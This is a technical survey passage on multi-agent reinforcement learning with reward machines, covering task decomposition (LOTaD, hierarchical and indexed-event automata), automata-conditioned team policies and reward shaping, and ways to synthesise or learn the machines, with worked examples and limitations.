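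Splitting the task helped even where the agents could do little at the same time. In Overcooked, one agent might handle the onions while the other plates and delivers the soup. The second agent cannot do this until the soup is ready, but it can fetch a plate and wait near the pot.

In the first ablation (an experiment that removes one part of a method to see what it contributes), Shah and colleagues removed the agents' view of the overall task. Without it, LOTaD mostly failed at Repairs and learned more slowly and less steadily in Cramped-Corridor. The change made no significant difference in the other three environments, where agents do not get in each other's way. These results fit the explanation about blocking well.

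In the second experiment, Shah and colleagues varied the number of candidate splits in Four-Buttons, with ten training runs for each setting. Learning was harder with very few or very many candidates. A short list may contain no good split, and a long one takes too many episodes to explore. They warn that chance, the choice of task and the value of β may all have influenced this result.

LOTaD still picks its ten candidate splits by their scores for size and balance, and training cannot add to them. If all ten suit the environment badly, LOTaD will not find a good one.

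### A hierarchy of reward machines

LOTaD keeps the same split for a whole episode. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with a Hierarchy of Reward Machines* (Zheng and Yu, 2024) instead reassigns agents as the task proceeds. It focuses on teams whose members depend on each other so closely that each agent's sub-task machine would be almost as large as the team machine.

Their main example, the Pass domain, has three agents in one room who all need to get into the next. The door between the rooms is open only while agents hold down two of four buttons, a, b, c and d. A solution looks like this:

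1. Agents 1 and 2 hold buttons a and b, and agent 3 goes through.
2. Agent 1 stays on a, agent 3 presses c on the far side, and agent 2 goes through.
3. Agent 3 stays on c, agent 2 presses d, and agent 1 goes through.

A single reward machine for this task has 32 states and 24 different paths from start to finish. The paths come from four plans, each of which the agents can carry out in six different arrangements. Zheng and Yu avoid writing out all 24 by arranging events in levels, where an event at one level summarises several events at the level below:

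- Level 1 contains simple events, such as "agent i presses a" or "agent i reaches the other room".
- Level 2 contains the four plans, with placeholders i, j and k for the agents.
- Level 3 contains one event, "the team has passed", which occurs when any of the plans succeeds.

Every event has its own small reward machine, which outputs 1 when the event occurs. A program can build the two-state machines at level 1. Each plan needs a four-state machine, while the team's machine has only two states.

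At the upper levels, a policy chooses sub-tasks from the level below and assigns them to agents. Zheng and Yu call such a choice an option. Each agent must belong to exactly one of the chosen sub-tasks, and success in those sub-tasks must move the current machine to a new state. An option ends when a machine changes state or after 50 steps, and the policy then chooses again. At the bottom level, each agent learns ordinary movements with one value table per machine state, as in the single-agent method.

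An option can last many steps, so the update for the upper levels has to allow for that. If an option o lasts τ steps and moves the machine from u to u′, the program moves its estimate of Q(u, o) towards

G + γ^τ max Q(u′, o′),

where G is the discounted reward collected along the way. With γ = 0.95, the setting for the Pass domain, an option that takes 20 steps reduces the value of what follows to 36%.

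In this domain, the rules leave little to learn at the upper levels. The top policy chooses among 24 assignments, all of which can solve the task, and each stage of a plan then gives every agent one target. Much of the coordination therefore comes from the person who wrote the plans, and the agents mainly have to learn how to reach their targets.

Zheng and Yu compared their method with the projection method of Neary and colleagues, independent learners that share one team machine, and an older two-level method whose top level does not track the stage of the task. They ran each method ten times on three kinds of task.

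In the first task, teams of two, three or five agents had to occupy a set of landmarks. The hierarchy did best with every team size. The projection method eventually did well but was unstable, and the other two methods failed to learn good policies for the larger teams. In a task modelled on Minecraft, three agents had to collect objects, sometimes at the same moment, and the hierarchy again did best. In the Pass domain, only the hierarchy learned to get the team through the door.

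These tasks depend on several agents acting at once, which is hard for the projection method because its machines read one event at a time. In the buttons task, Neary and colleagues handled simultaneous presses by adding events for stepping on and off, and a similar encoding might have made the comparison closer. In the Pass domain, the projection method and the independent learners received the 32-state machine, which contains the same 24 solutions, but not the grouping into plans. The older two-level method had only the simple events. Zheng and Yu acknowledge that their approach requires a great deal of human knowledge.

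### Giving each occurrence of an event its own automaton

Klukas and Neary remove the search for local event sets. They start from the observation that an event may occur more than once in a task, and that different agents may be suited to different occurrences.

In Chess-Maze, a task with a knight, a king and a rook, one route requires the team to press the yellow plate twice. The first time, only the knight can reach it, by jumping over walls. The second time, the rook has to hold it down while the knight holds the blue plate. If the rook's local event set contains "yellow plate pressed", the rook has to track both presses, although it plays no part in the first.

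Klukas and Neary therefore label each event with the machine state in which it occurs, and call the result an indexed event. The team machine for the buttons task has eight events but twelve transitions, so it has twelve indexed events. For example, agent 2 stepping onto the red button counts as one indexed event in u₂, when nobody is on the button, and as another in u₄, when agent 3 is already on it.

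Each indexed event gets a small automaton with three states:

- armed: the team is not at the stage where this event can occur, but may still reach it
- active: the team is at that stage now
- resolved: the team can no longer reach that stage.

The automaton reads its own event and any other event that changes its status, and ignores the rest. Three of the twelve automata for the buttons task behave as follows:

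| Team machine in | G from u₁ | 2on from u₂ | Goal from u₆ |
|---|---|---|---|
| u_I | armed | armed | armed |
| u₁ | active | armed | armed |
| u₂ | resolved | active | armed |
| u₃, u₄ or u₅ | resolved | armed | armed |
| u₆ | resolved | resolved | active |
| u₇ | resolved | resolved | resolved |

When agent 2 steps onto the red button, the automaton for "2on from u₂" goes from active back to armed, because agent 2 might step off before agent 3 arrives and would then have to return. The status becomes resolved only when the red button has worked.

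Klukas and Neary prove that the parallel composition of all these automata rebuilds the team machine. The theorem requires the team machine to be deterministic and to have exactly one state with no way out. That state must be final, and every state must be reachable from the start and have a path to the final one. The composition is then isomorphic to the team machine, meaning that their reachable states match one to one, which is a stronger relation than bisimilarity.

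The proof uses the active status. Every state u except the last has at least one outgoing transition, and the automaton for that transition is active only in u, so the full list of statuses uniquely identifies the team machine's state. The active status also prevents extra moves, because an event can occur in the composition only if the automaton for its transition is active, which happens only when the team machine is in the state where that transition starts.

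So a designer no longer has to try out event sets and test each split. But the theorem doesn't cover every task. The July 2020 version of the buttons machine doesn't meet the conditions because it had a failure state, u₈, with no path to success.

The automata also have to exchange a lot of information. In the buttons task, the event R changes the status of ten of the twelve automata, so any agent responsible for one of those ten needs to know when R occurs.

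### Contracts and repeated reassignment

The small automata describe what has to happen, and Klukas and Neary then have to decide who does it. They borrow an idea from engineering called an assume/guarantee contract, which specifies what a component may rely on and what it must deliver in return. In their version, a contract consists of:

- a set of indexed events
- the automata for those events
- a time limit for each event
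- a required success probability for each event
- a rule for which event the team attempts next.

Any agent satisfies a contract if its trained policy brings about each event within the time limit, with at least the required probability, from every position in which the team could enter that stage. One agent can then replace another without anyone having to re-examine the rest of the team, provided the new assignment is physically possible. The knight, for instance, cannot hold down two plates at once.

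The success probability required for each event depends on the target for the whole team. If six events must succeed one after another and the target is 0.95, each needs about 0.991 if the requirements are equal. If one agent can't get above 0.97 on its event, the other five events need about 0.996 each.

The agents' abilities are unknown at the start, so Klukas and Neary alternate between assigning and training:

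1. The program estimates how often each agent's current policy brings about each event. For a pair of agent and event without a policy, the estimate is 0.
2. An optimiser chooses a route through the team machine, an agent for each event and the required probabilities. It looks for the choice that meets the team's target with the smallest total shortfall between required and current performance.
3. The program trains up to ten of the chosen policies, starting with those that are furthest below their requirements.
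4. It measures their success again and returns to the second step.

The loop ends when no policy falls short, when no assignment can meet the target, or when the training budget runs out. Each agent-event pair also has its own training limit. Once a pair reaches it, the optimiser treats the pair's success rate as fixed. If that rate is too low, the optimiser must find another agent or another route.

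### The Chess-Maze run

In Chess-Maze, the pieces move roughly as in chess, on a map of 16 by 21 cells. Some gates open only while different pieces hold down several plates at the same time. The task ends when the king reaches the throne, which no other piece can do. A move goes astray with probability 0.2, and a piece that lands in lava can no longer act.

Two routes lead to the throne. The program first chose the upper route and assigned its first yellow plate to the king. After about 0.94 million training steps, the king succeeded at the plate only 1% of the time and reached the throne from the last stage in 55% of attempts. Klukas and Neary suggest that slips into lava may partly explain the failures at the throne. Giving the yellow plate to the knight would not have fixed the route, because only the king can complete the last stage.

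The program then switched to the lower route. The estimated success probabilities changed as follows:

| Event on the lower route | 1.31 million steps | 1.88 million | 2.50 million | 2.75 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press the blue plate for the first time | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Press the red plate | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hold the blue plate while another piece holds yellow | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
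| Hold the yellow plate while another piece holds blue | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Press the plate labelled P | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| King reaches the throne | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The improvements in the first two rows came after the program had reassigned those plates to the knight. The blue plate in the third row took longer. At 2.50 million steps, the program was trying the two simultaneous presses in the opposite order, which did not help. It then assigned plate P to the rook, which left the knight free to take the blue plate.

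The six final probabilities multiply to about 0.96, just above the target of 0.95. The team then completed the maze in a recorded run. This was a single demonstration with one training seed, so it illustrates how reassignment works but doesn't show how reliably it finds a good team.

### How the contract method compares

Klukas and Neary ran a broader comparison on Cooperative Buttons, Four-Buttons and Asymmetric-Advantages, with LOTaD, ATAD and Monolithic as baselines. Their teams had a 100% success rate in the final tests, while the baselines were less reliable in some environments. The evaluation conditions differed slightly, since Klukas and Neary's agents always took the action they rated best, while the baseline agents still chose with some randomness.

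The baselines also took about 7 to 11 times as long to train. In Cooperative Buttons, for example, median training times were 1.1 seconds for the contract method and 10.2 to 10.8 seconds for the baselines. These times come from short pilot runs with three seeds, which ended after a fixed number of steps rather than at a given success rate. The contract method learned with value tables and the baselines with neural networks, so the difference may come largely from the learning algorithm. Klukas and Neary say that the pilots do not separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the contracts, or show how large the speed-up would be in full training.

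The contract method has the team attempt only one event at a time. In Four-Buttons, one agent could walk to the blue button while the other walks to the yellow one, but under this method the second agent waits. Two walks of ten steps then take 20 steps instead of 10. With γ = 0.95, the final reward is worth 0.36 instead of 0.60. Klukas and Neary found somewhat longer episodes in some environments and name concurrent work as a future goal.

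The contract method is also limited because it requires waiting agents to stay out of the way. In Repairs, a robot that idles inside the hazardous region would keep the others out. LOTaD can learn to move that robot, but the contract method would need a waiting policy that first takes it somewhere harmless.

The success probabilities are estimates too. A contract refers to the worst position from which an agent might start, but the program measures average success over 128 test episodes with sampled starting positions. If a policy succeeds in all 128, Hoeffding's inequality, which Klukas and Neary mention for measuring the uncertainty, gives a lower bound of only about 0.89 on its average success rate, with 95% confidence. An exact binomial calculation raises the bound to 0.977, but six events at that rate would still reduce the team's probability of success to 0.87. Neither bound rules out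 a rare starting position from which the policy always fails.

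## Can one team learn to carry out tasks it was not trained on?

Each team described so far learns one task and must be retrained for a new one. *Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2025) trains one team on a stream of random tasks. The tasks are part of each policy's input, so a user can give the team new ones after training.

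Each agent receives its own automaton at the start of an episode, so there is no team machine to split. The team succeeds only if all the automata reach a final state. Each automaton works like a task-completion machine, though it may also contain a failure state. Every agent sees the whole grid and all the automata because it may have to help a teammate.

In one of the test grids, two agents must reach numbered tokens in two rooms. A room's door is open only while an agent stands on a button of the same colour. Agent 1's task might be "reach token 6, then token 8", and agent 2's "reach token 5, then token 6". Each automaton reads only the tokens its own agent reaches, so the tasks do not mention doors or buttons, and the agents must learn to open doors for each other. These automata also cannot require two agents to act at the same moment, as the red button does in the buttons task.

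### Replacing each automaton with what remains of it

If a policy receives only the automata from the start of the episode, it has to infer from history how far each task has progressed. Yalcinkaya and colleagues avoid this by updating the automata as events occur. When agent 1 reaches token 6, the program makes the next state of that agent's automaton the new initial state and reduces the result to the smallest equivalent automaton. The agent then receives the automaton for "reach token 8" as input.

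This gives the policy the same information as the machine state in earlier methods, in a form that carries over between tasks. Many longer tasks reduce to "reach token 8" once their earlier steps are done, so practice on one helps with the others.

Let J(π) be the probability that a joint policy π, which may use the whole history, completes all the automata. Let J′(π′) be the expected discounted reward of a policy π′ that sees only the current environment state and the remaining automata, with a reward of 1 when the whole team has finished. Yalcinkaya and colleagues prove that

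max J′(π′) → max J(π) as γ → 1.

The proof follows the earlier argument for pairing the environment state with the machine state, but replaces the machine state with the remaining automata. As γ approaches 1, the discounted reward approaches the probability of success.

The experiments used γ = 0.99, at which the two objectives can still rank plans differently. Suppose one plan finishes in 10 steps with probability 0.9, and another is certain to finish in 40 steps. Their discounted values are about 0.81 and 0.67, so training favours the less reliable plan.

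### Rewarding each agent for its own task

The team reward arrives only when the last automaton is complete, which makes credit assignment hard. If each agent earned a reward only for its own task, it would have no reason to help. Yalcinkaya and colleagues keep the team reward R and add potential-based shaping, a method that Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, developed for single agents. The potential Φᵢ is a score of states. Here it is 1 if agent i's automaton is complete and 0 otherwise, and the agent's reward for a step from state s to state s′ is

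Rᵢ = R + γΦᵢ(s′) − Φᵢ(s).

With γ = 0.99, an agent receives an extra 0.99 when it completes its own task and loses 0.01 on every later step.

To see the effect on a whole episode, add up the discounted extra rewards over N steps:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᴺΦ(s_N) − γᴺ⁻¹Φ(s_N₋₁)] = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

All the middle terms cancel. If the process never ends, γᴺ shrinks to 0 and only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent cannot influence its starting state, so shaping changes every policy's total by the same amount and leaves the best policies unchanged.

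*Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) applies this sum to teams and shows that shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, the joint policies from which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves the same when each agent has its own potential, as the agents do here.

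Shaping can still affect which equilibrium the agents learn. Devlin and Kudenko used a game in which the first agent chooses between a safe reward of 9 and a gamble on coordination. If it gambles, both agents earn 10 for picking the same action and lose 10 otherwise. Without shaping, the agents settled on the outcome worth 10 in 72% of 100 runs. A potential that rose towards that outcome increased this to 100%. A potential that favoured the mismatch reduced it to 0%, and the agents took the safe reward instead.

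### Why the end of the episode matters

In a finite episode, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) does not vanish and depends on the state in which the episode ends. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that this can change the best policy. In Devlin and Kudenko's game, each episode had three moves, and the last one returned the agents to the start, which cancelled any bonus for the mismatch. Grześ stops the game after two moves. A large enough potential on the mismatch then creates a new equilibrium in which both agents choose to lose 10. Setting the potential to 0 in whatever state an episode ends fixes this.

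Yalcinkaya and colleagues cite Devlin and Kudenko's proof, which covers endless processes, but their episodes are finite. As written, their formula gives an agent that has finished its task a potential of 1 at the end of the episode, so the agent keeps a bonus for its own task even when the team fails.

Suppose agent 1 has two choices. It can finish its own task for certain, leaving no time to help agent 2, or it can help first, in which case both agents finish with probability 0.4 and otherwise neither does. Helping is better for the team objective, with an expected value of 0.4 compared with 0 for working alone. Ignoring discounting, however, agent 1's shaped reward is 1 if it works alone and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 if it helps, so it prefers to work alone. If the final potential were 0, the agent would still get its bonus on finishing but would lose it on the last step, and helping would again be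 the better choice.

### Encoding automata as vectors

A neural network that takes automata as input has to learn what they mean while learning how to move. Yalcinkaya and colleagues separate the two jobs by first training an encoder that turns an automaton into a vector, called an embedding, and then keeping the encoder fixed while the agents learn.

The idea comes from earlier work on single agents. In *Compositional Automata Embeddings for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the encoder learns in a dummy environment with a single state, where it outputs events directly and the automaton moves accordingly. The only difficulty is picking events that complete the task. *Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a guarantee that two automata have the same embedding exactly when they express the same task. The distance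 between two embeddings also reflects how differently the automata behave, and policies learned better with these embeddings than with the 2024 ones.

The encoder treats an automaton as a graph, with a node for each state and an edge for each transition. In each round, every node updates its vector using its neighbours' vectors. The encoder runs n rounds for an automaton with n states, which is enough for information from the whole graph to reach the initial state. The initial state's vector then becomes the embedding.

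A random generator creates each training task by starting with a chain of steps, such as "reach token 1 while avoiding token 2", and redirecting a few transitions at random. The result might be "reach 1 while avoiding 2, but if you reach 3 first, you must also reach 4". The encoder trains on automata with up to ten states, though large ones are rare, and the policies train on automata with at most five states. Some agents receive an automaton whose task is already complete, so they learn to help their teammates.

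### What each remedy contributed

Yalcinkaya and colleagues trained policies with every combination of the three remedies, using five random seeds each and 10 million steps per run. They used two kinds of grid, Buttons and Rooms, each with a two-agent and a four-agent version. The agents start in nearly symmetric positions in the Buttons grids, and in rooms with different tokens in the Rooms grids.

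The policies without updated automata used a recurrent network to infer progress from history, and none exceeded a success probability of 0.5 in either two-agent grid. Without shaping, all policies found only poor solutions in every grid, so the shaping reward helped in practice despite the gap in the proof.

The pretrained embeddings had a more mixed effect. The table gives success rates on randomly generated tasks that the program assigned to agents at random. Each figure is an average over five seeds, with 1,000 test episodes per seed.

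| Grid | Up to 5 states, pretrained encoder | Up to 5 states, encoder learned with the policy | Up to 10 states, pretrained encoder | Up to 10 states, encoder learned with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons, 2 agents | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Rooms, 2 agents | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Buttons, 4 agents | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Rooms, 4 agents | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.28 |

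With two agents, the pretrained encoder gave no advantage on these tasks and did worse on the larger automata. It did better on tasks where every step had a token to avoid, with 0.87 against 0.79 in the Rooms grid. With four agents, it did better on every kind of task. But the four-agent policies without the pretrained encoder ran in 32 parallel environments instead of 64, because the larger networks exhausted the memory, which may explain part of the gap.

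Four agents also succeed less often than two because they usually have more to do. In training, a team of n agents gets between 1 and n real tasks, with each number equally likely. If the tests used the same mix and each real task succeeded independently with probability 0.88, which matches the 0.82 success rate for two agents in Buttons, four agents would have a success rate of 0.73, close to the measured 0.74. The same calculation for Rooms predicts 0.79, against a measured 0.80. Adding agents therefore seems to have reduced success mainly by adding tasks.

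The fall in success on larger automata is harder to explain in this way. A team that completes one task with probability 0.82 would complete two such tasks in a row with probability 0.67, but the two-agent Buttons team had a success rate of only 0.52 on automata with up to ten states. That test also included small automata, so the success rate on those with six to ten states was presumably lower.

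The test tasks used the same grids and tokens as training. Only the automata were new, and they combined familiar events in longer or different ways. A user could not introduce a new token without further training.

### Assigning tasks by learned values

During training, each agent also learns a value function, which estimates the reward the agent can expect from a given state and set of automata. At the start of a test episode, the program adds up the agents' estimates for every possible assignment of tasks and picks the assignment with the highest sum. Unlike a method that learns one fixed split, this method can assign each new set of tasks without more training.

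In the Rooms grids, choosing which agent gets which task raised success with the pretrained encoder from 0.87 to 0.90 for two agents and from 0.80 to 0.83 for four. An agent that starts near token 3 is a better choice for a task involving that token than one behind a closed door. In the Buttons grids, success rose by no more than 0.01, because the agents are in nearly identical positions and swapping their tasks makes little difference.

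Yalcinkaya and colleagues describe the chosen assignment as optimal, but this holds only if the value functions are accurate and rank assignments by the team's chance of success. If each agent still receives a bonus for finishing its own task, the sum of their values can favour an assignment in which one agent often finishes but the team fails more often than it would under another assignment.

### Holding doors and taking shorter routes

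In one recorded Buttons episode, agent 1 had to reach token 6 and agent 2 had to reach token 8, with both tokens in the same room. Agent 2 pressed the red button while agent 1 waited by the door. Agent 1 then stepped into the doorway, which kept the door open after agent 2 left the button. The two entered the room one after the other, and neither had to go back to reopen the door.

In one Rooms episode, agent 1 was a helper with no task of its own. Agent 2's task was "reach token 0, or reach token 1 and then token 5". Tokens 1 and 5 were in agent 2's room, and token 0 was behind a door. Agent 1 stood on the red button so that agent 2 could reach token 0 and finish with one token instead of two. Agent 1 then kept out of agent 2's way. Yalcinkaya and colleagues call this short-circuiting the task, though the automaton explicitly allows both routes.

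Nobody programmed either behaviour, but Yalcinkaya and colleagues present them as individual examples and do not report how often they occur.

### What the method requires

The method needs a fixed labelling function, and Yalcinkaya and colleagues acknowledge that sufficiently precise labels may be hard to obtain outside a simulation.

The policies also assume full observability. In the original buttons task, agent 1 cannot observe its teammates' positions, so the policies would lack part of their input. The search for the best assignment tries every permutation of the tasks, which is 24 for four agents and more than 3.6 million for ten. All the experiments used small discrete grids with five possible moves, so they provide no evidence about robots that move continuously.

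## Where do the machines come from?

Most of the methods so far start from a machine that a person wrote. A program can also derive one from a goal stated in logic and a model of the environment, infer one from recorded episodes, or translate a description in ordinary language into one. Each of these approaches saves the designer some work but requires other input.

| Source | What the designer supplies | What the program supplies |
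|---|---|---|
| Writing by hand | Events, machine states, transitions, final and failure states | Nothing |
| Synthesis from logic | Events, a model of what each agent can do and observe, a goal formula | The team machine and one machine per agent |
| Learning from experience | Events, a division into sub-tasks, a signal that each sub-task is complete | One machine per agent |
| Translation from language | A task description, a description of the scene, images | Events, the machine and the event detector |

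### Writing by hand

A designer who writes a team machine has to choose the events, decide what each one does in each machine state, and mark the states in which the team has succeeded or can no longer succeed. The machine for the buttons task has eight events, eight states and twelve transitions. The transitions for stepping off the red button, for example, are easy to overlook. A forgotten transition causes no error message, because an event without a transition leaves the machine in its current state.

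The work of building a reward machine grows quickly when parts of a task can happen in any order. If a team has to press n buttons in any order, the machine needs 2ⁿ states, one for each set of buttons the team may have already pressed.

Any machine that rewards this task correctly needs a different state for each subset of buttons already pressed. Take any two different subsets, and let P be one that contains a button missing from the other. Pressing every button outside P then finishes the task from P but not from the other subset. A machine that was in the same state for both subsets would give the same reward in both cases, so one of the rewards would be wrong.

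| Buttons | States, fixed order | States, any order | Total states with a separate machine per button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 20 |
| 20 | 21 | 1,048,576 | 40 |

In the last column, each button has its own two-state machine, so splitting a task can save the designer work as well as help the agents learn. In the rendezvous task, the agents can arrive at the meeting cell in any order and later reach their goals in any order. The team machine for two agents has eight states, four before the meeting and four after it. For ten agents, the team machine would have 2,048 states, while each agent's own machine needs only four.

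Ordering rules make a machine smaller. If a team has to visit two red, two blue and two green objects in any order, the machine needs 64 states, one for each subset of objects already visited. If the team must visit both red objects before any blue one, and both blue objects before any green one, only ten of those subsets can occur.

A designer may therefore be tempted to impose an order that the task does not need. In *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines*, Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024) warn that a designer can also do this by accident. The agent then learns the best policy for the reward machine, which may not be the best for the task. For example, if the reward machine requires collecting mail before coffee, an agent that starts beside the coffee machine has to leave and come back later.

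Ardon, Furelos-Blanco and Russo (2023), in *Learning Reward Machines in Cooperative Multi-Agent Tasks*, add that designers often do not know a task's structure in advance. A hand-written machine strongly biases what the agents learn, so a wrong guess about the structure can hinder their learning.

### Deriving a machine from a goal and a model

Varricchione and colleagues, extending a 2023 paper, synthesise team machines automatically. The designer states the goal in a fragment of alternating-time temporal logic, a formal language for describing what a group of agents can bring about. The fragment has three kinds of formula, used to state that the team can make something true at the next step, keep something true forever, or eventually make ψ true while keeping φ true until then.

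For the buttons task, the method works as follows:

1. The designer writes an abstract model of the environment. It has five states: no button pressed, yellow pressed, yellow and green pressed, all three pressed, and goal reached. Its actions are large steps such as "press green" rather than single moves on the grid. The model also lists which facts each agent can observe.
2. The designer writes the goal as ⟨⟨Agt⟩⟩ ⊤ U Goal. This means that the team, Agt, has a strategy that eventually makes Goal true. The symbol ⊤ means that there is no condition to maintain on the way.
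3. A program called a model checker searches for a strategy that achieves the goal in the model. The strategy has to be uniform, meaning that an agent chooses the same action in any two states it cannot tell apart.
4. The program converts the resulting plan into a team machine. Each model state on the plan becomes a machine state, and the effects of each action become the event that moves the machine on. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1.
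5. For each agent, the program merges the states that the agent cannot tell apart.

The resulting team machine has five states, compared with eight in the hand-written version. In the model, agents 2 and 3 press the red button in one joint action, so the four states that tracked their arrivals reduce to one. The agents' machines have four, four and three states, compared with four, five and four in the hand-written versions. The program also adds an error state to each machine, which this task never uses.

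The error state matters when the team must keep a condition true. In the office task, the agent must deliver coffee and mail without breaking a decoration. If it breaks one, the machine enters the error state and the agent can no longer earn the reward of 1. If the task is only to keep a condition true, the machine instead gives a reward of −1 when the condition fails.

If the model checker finds no strategy, the program produces no machine, and the designer knows before training that, according to the model, the team cannot do the task with what its members can observe. Without such a check, a machine may specify an impossible task. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) paired randomly generated reward machines with randomly generated grids. Most pairs had no solution; for example, the task might be to open a red door in a grid without doors. A single agent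 trained on such pairs learned to solve almost none of its test problems.

### What the synthesis assumes and how well it works

The method requires a safe abstraction, which means that for every step in the model, the agents must have some policy that carries it out in the real environment from any position that matches the model's starting state. If the model includes a step where agent 2 presses the green button but a wall blocks the way, the machine will reward a plan that the agents can't follow. Varricchione and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no safe abstraction that is both small enough to search and detailed enough to be useful.

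Given such a model, Varricchione and colleagues prove that the agents' machines and the team machine give the same reward at every step, so the designer does not need to test for bisimilarity. Their theorem covers only event sequences that follow the plan, whereas Neary and colleagues' theorem covers all sequences. Varricchione and colleagues also state bounds on the team's probability of success for arbitrary policies, but their proof relies on the theorem about planned sequences, so it supports the bounds only for policies that keep to the plan.

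In the buttons task and the ten-agent rendezvous task, agents learned about as fast with the synthesised machines as with the hand-written ones. A 25-agent team learned the rendezvous task in about as many steps as the ten-agent team, but the model checker took 23 hours to find the plan. It tests one combination of the agents' strategies at a time, and the number of combinations grows with the team.

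They also tried a task with continuous movement, in which two pursuers had to catch moving targets in a set order and then catch the last one at the same time. The pursuers with synthesised machines learned to do this, while a centrally controlled pair never succeeded during training. The centrally controlled pair received the same rewards but had no machine state to indicate which stage it had reached, so the result does not separate the benefit of splitting the task from the benefit of memory.

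One weakness is that the model checker returns a single plan. In the office task, that plan happened to put the mail before the coffee, whereas the hand-written machine allowed either order. The agent reached its best performance sooner with the synthesised machine when it used ordinary Q-learning, but sooner with the hand-written one when it used counterfactual updates. Varricchione and colleagues suggest that the hand-written machine did better there because it generates four training records per step instead of three.

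### Keeping every acceptable plan

A maximally permissive machine accepts every plan that reaches the goal in a planning model, which lists what each action requires and changes. Varricchione and colleagues developed the idea for single agents in 2024.

In one of their tasks, an agent has to build a bridge. It can combine wood and iron in a factory or wood and grass in a toolshed. It can gather the two materials in either order, so there are four possible sequences:

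- wood, iron, factory
- iron, wood, factory
- wood, grass, toolshed
- grass, wood, toolshed.

A machine built from one sequence rewards only that sequence. A machine built from a partial-order plan, which fixes only the necessary order, covers both ways of making one kind of bridge. The maximally permissive machine covers all four sequences. It gives a reward of −1 for each step until the bridge is finished, so the agent has a reason to find the quickest way.

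Varricchione and colleagues prove that the best policy under the permissive machine is at least as good as the best policy under a machine built from any single plan, because the permissive machine accepts everything the single-plan machine accepts. Its best policy is also the best policy for the task itself if the planning model is adequate, meaning that at least one of the quickest ways to reach the goal follows one of the model's plans. If the designer leaves grass out of the model, the machine cannot reward an agent for building a rope bridge, even where that would be quicker.

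They tested the machines on three crafting tasks, each with ten maps of 41 by 41 cells. In all three, agents with permissive machines ended with higher rewards but took longer to converge. On one map, the agent had to collect either gold or a gem. The agent with the permissive machine chose the gem and finished in 60 steps. An agent whose machine required getting gold by way of a rope bridge took 63 steps. An agent whose machine required an iron bridge had not learned to finish after ten million training steps.

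The number of plans can grow exponentially with the number of actions. The published construction adds to this growth because it gives each order of events its own machine states. The bridge machine has nine states, although seven would be enough to record what the agent is carrying. For ten steps in any order, the construction gives more than six million states, but the task needs only 1,024. A standard minimisation algorithm could merge the surplus states, but only after a program had built them.

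With a permissive machine, the agents in a team also have to agree on a plan. Suppose the wood is already in place, and robot 1 fetches the other material while robot 2 operates the workshop. If robot 1 brings iron while robot 2 waits in the toolshed, each has done its part of an acceptable plan, but not the same plan, so they have no bridge. Varricchione and colleagues note that the agents would need some way to coordinate, such as communication, and leave this to future work.

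### Learning machines from experience

Ardon and colleagues need neither a finished machine nor a model of the environment. Each agent infers its own sub-task machine from its traces, which are records of the events in each episode. At the start, the machine has only an initial state and a final state, with no transition between them. Training then alternates between Q-learning and revising the machine:

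1. If the agent completes its sub-task, the program stores the trace as a goal trace. It also stores every shorter beginning of that trace as an incomplete trace, since the episode would have ended earlier if the task had been complete.
2. If the machine reaches its final state although the sub-task is not complete, the program stores the trace as a counterexample.
3. In both cases, a logic-based learning program called ILASP looks for a machine that ends in the final state on every goal trace and on no incomplete trace. If it finds none with the current number of states, it adds a state and tries again.
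4. If the machine has changed, the agent discards its value tables and starts learning them afresh.

An episode that runs out of time also adds an incomplete trace, but does not trigger a revision.

ILASP always returns a smallest machine that fits the traces, so the machine makes only the distinctions they require. Suppose agent 1 in the buttons task has recorded the trace Y, R, Goal and its shorter prefixes. A two-state machine that finishes on Goal fits all of them, but it leaves out the yellow and red buttons, so it cannot guide the agent through the earlier stages. A larger machine becomes necessary only if some failed episode contains Goal, and the grid layout may prevent that.

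The choice of traces therefore matters. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) points out that an agent already exploiting one machine mostly records near-optimal episodes, and may rarely record the failures or alternative routes that the learner needs to find intermediate states. The paper proposes adding artificial traces generated from the existing machine. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024), which also deals with errors in event detection, gives the learned machine a rejecting state for episodes that have reached a dead end.

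### What the agents learned, and what the designer still supplied

Ardon and colleagues tested the method on seven-by-seven grids, with five training runs for each setting. In the buttons task, teams with learned machines and teams with hand-written machines both reached the maximum reward. Teams without machines also succeeded, but they needed more training, though their final policies took fewer steps. In the two-agent rendezvous task, teams with learned machines soon succeeded, while those without machines failed.

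The machine that agent 2 learned in the buttons task had the right five states but lacked the transition for stepping off the red button. Ardon and colleagues explain that this transition does not contribute to the goal, so the search for a smallest machine left it out. The learned machine would therefore finish on the sequence Y, G, 2on, 2off, R, although agent 2 has left the button. This sequence cannot occur in the grid, because R occurs only while both agents are on the button, but it could occur if the detector for R were less reliable.

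Learning one machine for the whole team did not work in either task. In the buttons task, ILASP ran out of time after an hour. Finding the smallest automaton that fits a set of examples is NP-complete, and a team machine has more states and longer traces than an individual one. In the rendezvous task, the team never succeeded in a million steps, so ILASP had no goal trace to learn from.

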